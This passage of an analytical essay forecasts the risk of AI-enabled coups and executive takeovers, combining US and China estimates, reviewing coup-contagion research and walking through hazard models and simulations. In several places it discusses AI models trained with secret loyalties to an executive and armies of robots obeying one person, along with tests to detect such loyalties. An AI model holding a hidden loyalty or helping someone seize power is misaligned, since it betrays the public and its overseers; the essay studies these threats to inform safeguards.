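The timing of safeguards matters most for a one-shot risk. Extra scrutiny that halves the danger for one year cuts an 8% one-shot risk to 4% if the opportunity comes that year, and does nothing otherwise. The same scrutiny lowers a continuing risk of 8% over five years only to 7.2%. The obvious times to concentrate protection are when a company automates its research and when an army chooses whose orders its robots will follow.

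That second choice could last a long time. Davidson told Filan that automating the army and government would settle in advance whom the AI would support in a constitutional crisis. Filan worried about making the law too hard to break, since the United States began with an illegal separation from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a nuanced version of today's law might lock in too much. A safeguard designed for one decisive moment therefore needs a legitimate way for people to revise it, although each revision may give a plotter another opportunity.

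Defenders can also try more than once to catch a plotter. Davidson suggested that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure facility, where researchers could examine them years later with better tests. A digital fingerprint could confirm that each copy matched the model in use. If each year's tests had an independent 20% chance of exposing a secret loyalty, the chance of discovery within five years would be 67%. An executive would have to weigh that risk before training a loyalty into the model, so the later tests could deter a plot even if the opportunity came only once.

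## Combining the risk across the leading AI states

The United States and China lead in AI at the end of 2026, with American companies' best models some months ahead of Chinese companies'. A forecaster who has estimated the risk in each country still has to combine the two estimates, and the result depends on how the risks are linked and which question the forecast is meant to answer.

### Different events in the two countries

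The forecast covers coups, executive takeovers and company-led takeovers in the United States. In China, it covers personal consolidation, in which a leader removes the last limits on his power.

Davidson thinks the Chinese event is more likely. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said that China and Russia face a very large risk "in the fullness of time", because their rulers have already completed half or more of the steps. Such a ruler could use his power to push AI systems loyal to him into every part of society. Davidson added that people in China might not call this a coup, since it could amount to "cementing the system that already exists". He didn't estimate its probability. His preferred remedy was for others who still have some power in those countries to see the danger early and outmanoeuvre the ruler, but he admitted that the problem sometimes feels hopeless.

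His argument is about how likely the event is, not how much it would change. Suppose a forecaster gives the United States Davidson's 10% and China 40%, a figure invented for this example. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%. But 36 of those 46 percentage points are cases where only China has a takeover, so most of the combined risk would be that of an autocracy becoming more entrenched. Publishing the two estimates separately as well is clearer.

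The windows may also open at different times. Davidson described to the Future of Life Institute a future in which the United States gets through its dangerous period, China develops similarly powerful AI a few years later, and Xi Jinping uses it to cement his control. At a hazard of 2% a year, if China's window opened two years later, its risk over a five-year forecast would fall from 9.5% to 5.8%.

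### Why the risks are linked

The most obvious link between the two countries' risks is the technology. If AI becomes good enough to replace soldiers in one country, the other country's army will probably be able to use similar systems soon afterwards.

A secret loyalty in a widely sold model could reach every government that bought it. This matters more for the allies and customers of the United States and China than between the two countries, since Davidson expects national security concerns to stop adversaries from selling each other their most powerful systems. Davidson suggested selling AI with guardrails against its use in an executive takeover. Filan replied that buyers might not trust the seller to have changed nothing else. Refusing to sell may only delay the problem, because Davidson expects China eventually to supply autocracies with AI.

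Rivalry between the two countries could also raise the risk in both. Davidson told the Future of Life Institute that geopolitical competition pushes armies to automate as soon as the technology is reliable. A president could use international tension to justify an army of robots that obeys him, and dismiss the officers who object.

In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that coups become less likely during enduring conflict between states. They argue that prolonged conflict closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. A tense peace between nuclear powers may not have the same effect. Still, a forecaster shouldn't assume that rivalry raises every hazard, because it could make an executive takeover more likely and a coup by generals less likely.

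One state could also intervene in another. In one of Davidson's scenarios, the United States is far ahead in AI and sells India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests, or gives chosen Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI. Foreign powers have rarely imposed a new regime. Buchheim and Ulbricht count 16 cases between 1946 and 2010, or 0.18% per country per year. A nuclear-armed state would presumably be a much harder target than most.

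Intervention could become more likely after a takeover. Davidson told AXRP that power in the United States is spread among groups that value democracy, trade and friendly countries such as Britain. He also said that competition between American companies holds down the price of the AI they sell abroad. A dictator could pursue only American power and force those companies to charge extortionate prices. Filan added that people who carry out coups are probably more aggressive than most, and Davidson agreed.

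### Whether coups spread

Imitation is another possible link between states' risks. Li and Thompson (1975), in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis*, applied three statistical models to successful and failed military coups between 1946 and 1970. They concluded that coups affected the probability of later coups elsewhere, and suggested that news spreading through regional and global networks encouraged imitation.

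Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that those methods could not distinguish contagion from other causes of clustering. If coups are ten times as common in Latin America as in Europe, a Latin American coup is ten times as likely to be followed soon by another in the same region, even if plotters ignore events abroad. A worldwide recession could also cause several coups at once. Li and Thompson did not control for either possibility. Their regional totals also combined coups that followed a coup in another country with repeat coups in the same country, which the coup trap could explain.

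Miller and colleagues tested the idea again with data from 1950 to 2010. They always controlled for a country's region and for time, then varied almost everything else, including the other controls and how long a foreign coup could go on having an effect. They also tried seven ways in which influence might travel:

- within a region
- between neighbours
- by distance
- between military allies
- by volume of trade
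- within groups of close trading partners
- between countries with the same official language.

Running every combination produced nearly 1.2 million models, of which only 2.1% showed a statistically significant positive effect, about what chance would produce. Trade gave the most support, but only about one in six of the trade models was significant. In models that predicted successful coups from earlier successes in the same region, 95% of the estimates were negative.

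Using the same method, Miller and colleagues found good evidence that protests, strikes and transitions to democracy spread between countries. They explain the difference from coups by who takes part. Crowds learn from abroad that a regime can fall and how to organise against it, whereas officers already know how to use force and can talk to one another directly. A coup's success depends mostly on loyalties inside the officers' own army.

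Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou argue in Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) that tests like these may cover too short a period to detect imitation. Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952 but became a model for others only after Nasser had become a regional hero. Similar coups followed in Iraq after 6 years, in Yemen after 10 and in Libya after 17, while most tests cover no more than three years. The objection applies less to Miller and colleagues, who tried periods of up to ten years, long enough to include Iraq's coup but not Libya's.

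Powell and Ben Hammou also think plotters learn from how the world responds to earlier coups. Egypt's General al-Sissi suffered no serious consequences for his 2013 coup, which may have encouraged Sudan's generals in 2021. A takeover in the United States or China could similarly encourage other plotters, since foreign governments would find it hard to punish either country.

Africa's recent coups have revived the argument about coup contagion. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* counts 11 successful military takeovers there since 2020 and suggests that plotters are copying one another's success. Four of the 11 were in Mali and Burkina Faso, so the coup trap may explain part of the cluster. The cluster may also be a coincidence, as *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* argued about the earlier coups in the wave.

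Coups can also make other governments more careful. Miller and colleagues found that leaders divided their armies into more separate organisations after coups elsewhere in their region, although this did not measurably reduce the number of coups. Powell and Ben Hammou cite evidence that arrests for coup plotting rise after attempts in neighbouring countries. A takeover in one leading AI state might similarly prompt the other to adopt safeguards.

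### What carries over to great powers

Research on whole political systems suggests that a common shock often explains why several fall together. Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016), in *Diffusion or Confusion?*, studied 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2004. They found that economic crises, which tend to hit neighbouring countries at the same time, triggered the collapse of autocracies. After a collapse, foreign examples influenced whether a democracy or another autocracy took over.

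The 2014 draft of that study, *A Two-Step Theory and Test of Democratic Waves*, shows that researchers can easily mistake geography for imitation. Many earlier studies tested only whether a country had democratic neighbours. By that standard, Mexico's democratisation in 2000 would count as evidence that democracy spreads, because Mexico borders the United States, which had been democratic for some 200 years. The draft also notes that ending a democracy requires only that elites decide to seize power, while creating one also requires public pressure. An AI-enabled takeover would need even fewer people, which makes it more like a coup than a protest movement. On this evidence, a forecaster should expect little direct imitation.

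Executive takeovers may be an exception, because the leader has to justify each step to legislators and voters. In *The Power of Example*, Selvik and Schmotz report strong evidence that democratic backsliding spreads worldwide. They argue that foreign examples embolden anti-liberal politicians by making backsliding look more acceptable and effective. A president asking for personal control of military AI could point to a rival country's leader who already had it.

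Goldring and Greitens (2019), in *The importance of regime similarity to explain democratic diffusion*, show that the breakdown of dictatorships often spreads through networks of similar regimes rather than to neighbouring countries. If takeovers followed the same pattern, a takeover in China would influence Russia more than it would influence the United States, and an American takeover would have most influence on other democracies.

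Hardly any of this research concerns the most powerful states. The main exception, *From Shocks to Waves* (Gunitsky 2014), argues that abrupt shifts of power among leading states set off the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. After such a shift, the rising power can impose its system by force, spread it through trade and patronage, or inspire imitators because its system appears to work better. AI could cause such a shift. But there have been only a few, and they mainly show how great powers affect other countries, so we cannot use them to estimate the correlation between the American and Chinese risks.

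The evidence therefore supports a common cause more strongly than direct contagion. Here, the common cause would be rapid AI progress, which a forecaster can represent with a shared-risk model.

### A shared-risk model

Statisticians call this a shared frailty model. The term comes from medical research, where members of one family may all be frailer than average for a reason that nobody has measured. Let h₁(t) and h₂(t) be the two states' average hazards, and let Z be an unknown factor, with an average of 1, that multiplies both. State 1 then has a hazard of Z × h₁(t) and state 2 has a hazard of Z × h₂(t). For any given value of Z the two risks are independent. If H₁ and H₂ are the average cumulative hazards, the probability that neither state has a takeover is:

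**P(neither) = the average of exp(−Z(H₁ + H₂)) over the possible values of Z**

The simplest version has two possible worlds. Suppose each state has a 5% risk overall. There is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, perhaps because AI can fully replace soldiers and safeguards are weak everywhere, in which case each state has a 20% risk. Otherwise, each state has a 1.25% risk.

| World | Chance | Risk in each state | At least one takeover | Both |
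|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Otherwise | 80% | 1.25% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| **Weighted average** | | **5%** | **9.2%** | **0.8%** |
| If the risks were independent | | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |

The correlation barely changes the chance of at least one takeover, but it more than triples the chance of two. The chance of at least one equals the sum of the two risks minus the chance of both. The sum here is always 10%, so raising the chance of both from 0.25% to 0.8% lowers the chance of at least one by the same amount, about half a percentage point.

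The model also produces something that looks like contagion, although one takeover does not cause another. A takeover in one state is evidence that the world is dangerous. It raises the probability of a dangerous world from 20% to 80%, which raises the other state's risk over the period from 5% to about 16%.

A forecaster who has allowed for a structural break already has a model of this kind, because AI that ended the dependence on people in one country could probably do so in another. The earlier figures of a 30% chance of a break, and a five-year risk of 13.9% with a break or 0.35% without one, give each state a 4.4% risk. Squaring 4.4% gives a 0.2% chance of both for two such states. Calculating the chance of both separately with and without a break, then weighting each result by the probability of that case, gives 0.6%.

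Z can also vary continuously. A common choice is a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance v, which gives P(neither) = (1 + v(H₁ + H₂))^(−1/v). If each state's risk stays at 5%, a variance of 1 gives a 0.5% chance of both and a variance of 5 gives 1.2%. The two-world version is usually better for a forecast because it is easier to argue about what would make the world dangerous than about a variance.

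A shared cause can also push the risks in opposite directions. A large American lead might raise the risk of a company-led takeover in the United States while delaying the danger in China. Suppose it is equally likely that the United States has a 9% risk and China 1%, or the reverse. Each state's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of both falls to 0.09%.

### Which figure answers which question

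When each leading state's risk of an AI-enabled takeover is small, we can estimate the chance of at least one takeover among them well enough by assuming the risks are independent.

Someone worried about who will control the most powerful AI needs to know the risk in the leading state, which is 5% in the example however correlated the states' risks are. Davidson told AXRP that a person concerned mainly with the very long term might focus on this risk, because a dictator in a weak country would probably have little influence over how humanity uses the resources of space. He added that a takeover in a weak country would still be awful for its people, and that the dictator might survive indefinitely by making a deal with a stronger state.

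If it isn't clear which state will lead, the forecaster can weight each state's risk by its chance of leading. For example, the United States might have an 80% chance of leading and a 5% risk of a takeover if it leads, and China a 20% chance of leading and a 20% risk if it leads. The probability of a takeover in the leading state would then be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%. Each state's risk should be estimated assuming that it leads, since a large lead may itself make a takeover easier.

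The chance that no free leading state remains depends on how many leading states are free now. If the only leading states are the United States and China, that chance is 5%, the risk of a takeover in the United States, because China is not free now. The chance of takeovers in both countries is the chance of a narrower outcome, in which both end up under entrenched personal rule.

If a second democracy joined the leading group, both would have to fall to leave no free state in the group. The chance of that would be 0.25% if their risks were independent and 0.8% in the two-world example. With three leading democracies at 5% each, the chance that all three fall is 0.0125% under independence and 0.16% with the shared risk, nearly thirteen times as high. The chance of at least one takeover drops only from 14.3% to 12.7%. Correlation therefore matters a lot to a forecast that relies on at least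 one of several free states surviving.

### When one takeover raises the other state's hazard

Direct influence needs a different calculation from a shared cause. Suppose two states each have a constant hazard of h, and a takeover in one multiplies the other's hazard by c for the rest of the window. The chance of at least one takeover is still 1 − exp(−2hT), because the multiplier has no effect until the first takeover has happened. Adding up over every possible date of the first takeover gives the chance of both, for any c other than 2:

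**P(both) = 1 − exp(−2hT) − [2/(2 − c)] × [exp(−chT) − exp(−2hT)]**

With a starting hazard that would give each state a 5% risk over five years on its own, the results are:

| Effect of one takeover on the other state's hazard | At least one | Both | Each state's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 9.75% | 0.13% | 4.9% |
| No effect | 9.75% | 0.25% | 5.0% |
| Multiplies it by 5 | 9.75% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
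| Multiplies it by 10 | 9.75% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

The first row represents a country that reacts to a takeover abroad by strengthening its safeguards. Even if a takeover in one country raises the other's risk tenfold, the chance of takeovers in both remains fairly low, because the first is itself unlikely and comes, on average, about halfway through the window.

Direct influence also changes each state's total risk. If an expert's 5% estimate for the United States already includes the possibility that a takeover in China would endanger American democracy, the forecaster must start from a slightly lower hazard to avoid counting that possibility twice.

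The effect need not be equal in both directions. An American dictator with a large lead in AI might subdue China, whereas a Chinese leader who tightened his control while behind in AI might affect the United States only by intensifying the rivalry. Suppose the risk of an American takeover is 5% and the new ruler would have a 30% chance of dominating China. The chance that one person ends up controlling both countries this way is 1.5%, six times the 0.25% chance of two independent takeovers.

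Shared risk and direct influence can also combine. If a takeover in one state multiplies the other's hazard by five in both the dangerous world and the safer one, the chance of takeovers in both states rises from 0.8% to 3.1%, while the chance of at least one stays at 9.2%. Nearly all of the 3.1% comes from the dangerous world, where a first takeover is much more likely and the other state's hazard is already high.

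## A full estimate and what moves it

In the central case, a rich, long-established democracy such as the United States has a 3.4% chance of losing its democracy to a coup or an executive takeover during a five-year window. Plausible changes to the inputs can put that figure anywhere from below 0.3% to 45%. Nobody seems to have published a full calculation of this kind for AI-enabled takeover. The best-known figures, such as the 10% that Davidson gave the Future of Life Institute, are informal guesses. Much of the method therefore has to come from research on cyberattacks and bioterrorism, where forecasters also combine limited data with judgement about AI.

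### The central case

The calculation has three inputs, and only one of them comes mainly from data.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hazard per year | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.2% | Data on past breakdowns, plus judgement about which countries to compare |
| Hazard multiplier for AI | 3 | 10 | 30 | Judgement |
| Length of the window | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | Judgement, informed by forecasts of AI progress |

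The central baseline is Treisman's estimate for the United States on V-Dem's measure of democracy. The low value is close to the best guess for 1,500 country-years without a breakdown, and the high value is close to the upper bound. Treisman's choice of predictors mattered less for the American figure than his choice of dataset. When he dropped the statistically insignificant predictors, his Polity estimate rose only from 0.04% to 0.05%, although Germany's hazard in 1932 fell from 115 to 62 times the American one.

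The central calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the baseline by the multiplier: 0.07% × 10 = 0.7% a year.
2. Multiply by the length of the window: 0.7% × 5 = 3.5%, a cumulative hazard of 0.035.
3. Convert to a probability: 1 − exp(−0.035) = **3.4%**.

With a multiplier of 1, the same calculation gives 0.35%, so about nine tenths of the 3.4% comes from the multiplier, which is a judgement.

Bioterrorism research offers a comparison for that judgement. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, a multiplier of about 7, if AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The median estimates of his 11 reviewers imply a multiplier of about 6. In the Forecasting Research Institute's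 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, a multiplier of 5.

Multipliers of 5 to 7 would lower the central estimate for a takeover to between 1.7% and 2.4%. The comparison is loose because AI that coaches a terrorist makes up for a lack of skill, while AI that replaces soldiers removes people who might refuse to help.

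The same research gives reason not to treat AI's effect on a person's abilities as the hazard multiplier. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the number of people who could make such a virus by eleven but the risk by only seven, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are much less likely to try. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* associated a fivefold AI boost in a laboratory trial with only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. An AI that made a plotter ten times as good at hacking might likewise multiply the hazard of a takeover by much less than ten.

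### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one input to its low and high values and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Probability at the low value | Probability at the high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hazard | 1.5% | 9.5% | 6.4 |
| Multiplier | 1.0% | 10.0% | 9.5 |
| Window | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.3 |
| All three together | 0.27% | 45% | 167 |

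When the risk is low, doubling any one input nearly doubles the probability. The high baseline is about 7 times the low one, the high multiplier is 10 times the low one, and the high window is about 3 times the low one. These differences multiply, so the cumulative hazard is 222 times as high in the high case as in the low case. The probability is only 167 times as high because the conversion formula flattens out as the risk grows.

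The first three rows never go above 10%, so publishing only those would hide how high the estimate can go. But the last row probably overstates the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

When two forecasters disagree, they can also work out how much of the gap comes from each input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine types of cyberattack by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose one forecaster holds the low case and another the high case. The baseline accounts for ln(6.67)/ln(222), or 35%, of their disagreement, the multiplier for 43%, and the window for 22%. If they agreed on the multiplier, their cumulative hazards would still differ 22-fold, so arguing only about AI would leave much of the dispute unsettled.

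### Changing the model

Another way to allow for AI, besides the multiplier, is to assume some chance of a break with the past. The earlier example used the same baseline and a 30% chance that the hazard rises to 3% a year when the window opens, which gave a five-year probability of 4.4%.

Another forecaster might think the outcome depends on a single opportunity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one company gains a decisive lead, a 20% chance that someone then tries to use it to seize power, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds. These numbers are judgements chosen for illustration, and they multiply to 4%. Adding the ordinary historical risk gives 1 − 0.96 × exp(−0.0035), or 4.3%.

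The three models give similar central results, but this is not evidence that any of them is right, since most of the inputs are judgements of a similar size. They differ in how they respond to the two inputs they share:

| Model | Central estimate | Baseline from 0.03% to 0.2% | Window from 3 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3.4% | 1.5% to 9.5% | 2.1% to 6.8% |
| Break | 4.4% | 4.3% to 4.9% | 2.7% to 8.3% |
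| Single opportunity | 4.3% | 4.1% to 5.0% | 4.2% to 4.7% |

More research on historical breakdowns would greatly improve the first estimate but hardly change the other two. In the break model, it is more useful to study the chance of a break and the hazard after it. Raising the chance of a break from 10% to 60% raises the estimate from 1.7% to 8.5%, and raising the later hazard from 1% to 10% a year raises it from 1.7% to 12%. In the model with a single opportunity, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three judgements that make up the 4%. A forecaster should therefore choose a model, or at least a few candidates, before deciding which input to study.

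### Simulating uncertain inputs

Low and high cases show how far an estimate can move but not how likely it is to move that far. To estimate that likelihood, forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a version for risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate the risk without AI, ask experts how AI would change each part of it, and simulate the total.

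For the multiplier model, a simulation works like this:

1. Give each input a probability distribution. Suppose each has a 90% chance of lying between its low and high values and follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts.
2. Draw one baseline, one multiplier and one window length.
3. Multiply them and convert the result to a probability.
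4. Repeat many times, then average the probabilities and sort them.

The results are:

| Result | Five-year equivalent or window probability |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.8% |
| Median | 3.9% |
| Mean | 6.0% |
| 95th percentile | 18% |

These are probabilities over the whole window, whatever its length. The median is slightly higher than the original 3.4% because the central baseline and window are slightly below the middle of their ranges on the lognormal scale. About 3 draws in 1,000 reach the high case's 45%.

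The mean, 6.0%, is the forecast, and it is the right probability to use when betting on whether a takeover will happen. The range from 0.8% to 18% describes how far that forecast might move if someone learned the true values of the inputs.

A simulation can also show which discovery would help most. If the forecaster learned that one input was exactly at the middle of its range, the 90% range for the probability would narrow as follows:

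| Input known exactly | 90% range |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 18% |
| Window | 0.9% to 16% |
| Baseline hazard | 1.1% to 14% |
| Multiplier | 1.3% to 12% |

Even if we knew the multiplier exactly, the estimate would still have a ninefold range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* similarly reports that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in the total for cyberattacks.

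The shape of the distribution also matters. For quantities without a natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. With multiplier values of 3, 10 and 30, the mean is 12.2, almost the same as the lognormal's 12.1. But PERT treats 30 as the maximum, while the lognormal gives a 5% chance of a higher value. A fixed maximum is difficult to defend because no one has observed AI replacing an army.

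### Inputs that move together

The simulation so far draws each input independently, which is probably wrong. A country with weak courts might have both a higher baseline and less protection against AI-enabled takeover, so high baselines would tend to go with high multipliers. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, the mean rises from 6.0% to 7.0% and the 95th percentile from 18% to 24%.

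Other correlations between the inputs reduce the spread. Fast AI progress could make takeovers easier and also end the window sooner. If the multiplier and the window's length had a correlation of −0.5, and the baseline were independent of both, the 95th percentile would fall to about 15%.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although better odds would presumably attract more attackers. That link would matter even more for takeovers, because plotters wait until their chances are good.

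Combining inputs from several experts can also distort the estimate. Suppose one expert gives a baseline of 0.03% and a multiplier of 30, while another gives 0.2% and 3. Over five years, the first expert's figures imply a probability of 4.4% and the second's imply 3.0%, for an average of 3.7%. A simulation that mixed their answers freely would also pair the two low figures, giving 0.4%, and the two high ones, giving 26%. The average would rise to 8.4% because of the high pair, a combination neither expert believes in. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random for each draw and taking every input from that person.

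### Why the mean can far exceed the median

Uncertainty about a multiplier is lopsided. If the best guess is 10, the true value could be 9 lower or 90 higher, so the high values raise the average by more than the low values reduce it.

Suppose the forecaster, less sure about the multiplier, widens its 90% range from 3–30 to 1–100. The median probability hardly changes, at 4.2%, but the mean rises from 6.0% to 10.1%. Almost three quarters of the draws now give a probability below the mean. A forecaster who reported only the median would miss the increase of about four percentage points in the chance of a takeover.

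Something similar happened in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, where nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. The mean loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated losses. The upper tail also became heavier as the experts considered more capable AI, which they had not yet seen in use. Estimates of takeover risk under transformative AI should probably have a heavy tail for the same reason.

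The tail influences the mean so much that a careless choice of range can reverse a result. In the same study, the expected losses from some attacks appeared to *fall* when the attackers had AI. The study used language models to simulate experts, and the models often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges for these attacks with AI than the researchers had used for the same attacks without it. The shorter tails lowered the mean, as did some small reductions in the estimates themselves. A takeover forecaster could make the same mistake by giving the baseline a wide range and the adjusted hazard a narrow one. Drawing the baseline first and then multiplying it, as in the simulation above, avoids this.

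Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. A takeover forecast can do this by modelling a break with the past separately.

### Why an uncertain hazard lowers the probability

If the hazard is uncertain, converting its average into a probability gives too high an answer. Suppose the true hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 19% a year, and is constant over a five-year window. The average hazard is 10%, which converts to a probability of 39.3%. But a hazard of 1% gives 4.9% and a hazard of 19% gives 61.3%, so the correct probability is the average of those two, 33.1%.

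Using a 10% hazard for every year is too high, because the average hazard falls to about 6% after five years without a takeover. It falls because of the same sorting that makes old democracies look safer.

The correction is small when the risk is low. With hazards of 0.1% and 1.9%, the average hazard gives 4.9% instead of the correct 4.8%. In the simulation, the average cumulative hazard gives 6.3% instead of 6.0%. The difference becomes too large to ignore with the wider range for the multiplier, where the average cumulative hazard gives 13.3% instead of 10.1%.

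Uncertainty about the hazard makes the probability higher than the median hazard would give, but lower than the average hazard would give. The second effect depends on the hazard staying high or low over the whole window. If it varied randomly from month to month, using its average would be nearly correct.

### Weighting rival models

A forecaster who can't choose between the models can give each one a weight and average their probabilities. The weights have to be judgements too. Statisticians often set them by how well each model fits the data, but these models all fit the historical record equally well because they differ only in what happens after AI arrives.

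Each model should enter the average with its mean probability, not the result for its central inputs, so that its own uncertainty counts. For the multiplier model, that means using 6.0% instead of 3.4%. The break and single-opportunity models already average over whether the break or the opportunity happens, though a fuller version would also allow for uncertainty about their other inputs. With illustrative weights:

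| Model | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves the historical risk unchanged | 20% | 0.35% | 0.1% |
| AI multiplies the historical risk | 40% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| AI may cause a break | 20% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| AI may create a single opportunity | 20% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **4.2%** |

Averaging is right only if the models are competing estimates of the same risk. If they describe different routes to power that could exist side by side, their risks add up. For example, if a president had a 3.4% chance of carrying out an executive takeover, as in the multiplier model, and a company independently had a 4% chance of seizing power through a decisive lead, the chance of at least one takeover would be 7.3%.

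All the models above also assume that the United States starts from a very low historical baseline, which some forecasters reject. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the country would not be a democracy by 2030. That implies a hazard of about 7% a year, roughly 100 times the central baseline.

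There are good reasons to discount the 25%. Some of the questions listed alongside it have vague criteria, and forecasters may count erosion that falls well short of a takeover. Metaculus gave only a 3% chance that Donald Trump would be in power beyond 2028. One commenter, formerly the top trader on the prediction market Manifold, said that long-term markets misprice unlikely events. Someone who thinks a 5% price should be 1% has to tie up 95 cents for perhaps four years to earn 5 cents, so the price may stay too high. But this affects markets where people stake money more than it affects Metaculus, where they only submit forecasts.

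If the forecaster gives this view even a 5% weight and treats the 25% as the probability for the window, the overall estimate rises from 4.2% to 5.3%, and nearly a quarter of the new total comes from this view. The forecaster should not also apply the AI multiplier to it, because the people who made the forecast may already have considered AI. Multiplying a hazard of 7% a year by ten would give a five-year probability of 97%.

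### Reporting the result

A forecast of "4.2%" suggests far more precision than the inputs support, and it also hides what the number depends on. A useful report gives a rounded probability, a range, the most important assumption and the conditions under which the forecast applies. For the worked example, it could read:

If AI becomes able to replace many soldiers and officials in the United States, there is about a 4% chance that a coup or executive takeover will end American democracy before safeguards are in place. If AI leaves the historical risk unchanged, the chance is about 0.4%. If AI multiplies that risk, the chance averages 6%, with a 90% range from about 1% to 18%. The estimate depends most on how much AI raises the historical rate, for which there is no direct evidence.

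A forecast should state the chance that the window opens separately from the risk if it does, so that readers can update the forecast without repeating the work. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A single blended figure would have gone out of date, but participants had separately estimated the risk in that case, so a reader could switch from the median expert's 0.3% a year to 1.5%.

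The survey treated safeguards the same way. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and a legal requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, the figure fell to 0.4%. A takeover forecast could likewise give one probability for a military whose robots obey a single person and another for a military where several institutions must approve the robots' orders. Policymakers could then see how much a safeguard reduces the risk, which they could not see from an overall estimate of 4%.

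The report should also say whether its main figure is a mean or a median, since in the wide-range simulation one was more than twice the other. It should list every input with its source. Righetti published an online calculator so that readers could enter their own assumptions, which is easy to do for a model with few inputs. A full list also makes errors easier to catch. When Murray and colleagues secretly replaced 3 of 12 probabilities with false ones before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, he objected to all three.

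## Checking the forecast and finding its errors

A forecaster can test the historical part of the estimate, because coups happen somewhere in most years and several teams have published coup forecasts. Nobody can test the part about AI yet, so the forecaster can only check whether its numbers are consistent with one another and change sensibly with new evidence.

### How well coup forecasts have done

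*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts any removal of a leader that breaks the country's own rules, which is a wider category than coups. About a third of these removals were military coups, and slightly more came through mass protests. The team had only 45 cases to learn from, dating from March 2001 to March 2014. They built seven duration models, which estimate how a leader's risk changes with time in office, and combined them into one forecast for up to 168 countries.

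The share of correct predictions is almost useless for judging such a model. The data covered 25,748 country-months, of which 44 had an irregular change, so a rule that always predicts "no change" is right 99.8% of the time. With a low threshold for issuing a warning, the model identified 22 of the 44 changes and raised 2,199 false alarms. By those counts it was right 91.4% of the time (the paper's text gives 98.8%), which is worse than that rule. A higher threshold cut the false alarms to 77 but identified only 4 changes. About half of those 81 warnings fell within six months of a real change, so many of the false alarms were for the right country but the wrong month.

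Researchers therefore prefer two other measures. AUC-ROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with an event than to a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUC-PR measures how often the model's warnings are right as it catches more of the events. Random guessing scores the share of cases that have an event, so 0.05 can be a respectable result when events are rare.

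Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, forecast coup attempts for 161 countries. They modelled successful coups and failed attempts separately and then combined them. Turkey, for example, had a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one, or about 10% for any attempt. The test results come from two pages on the team's blog, Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d’etat in 2017* (2017) and, for a later set of forecasts, Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*

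| Forecasts | Test data | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular changes, 2014 | 8 events in 3,772 country-months | 0.839 | – |
| Coup attempts, 2017 | 2007 to 2016 | 0.806 | 0.052 |
| Coup attempts, 2020 | 2010 to 2019, events in 1.2% of country-years | 0.810 | 0.047 |

The 2020 models scored about four times as high as guessing on AUC-PR, but most of their warnings would still have been false. An earlier tournament of forecasting methods had a similar result. According to The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog, most of the methods gave much the same forecasts, and they generally separated high-risk from low-risk countries well, but none was very precise.

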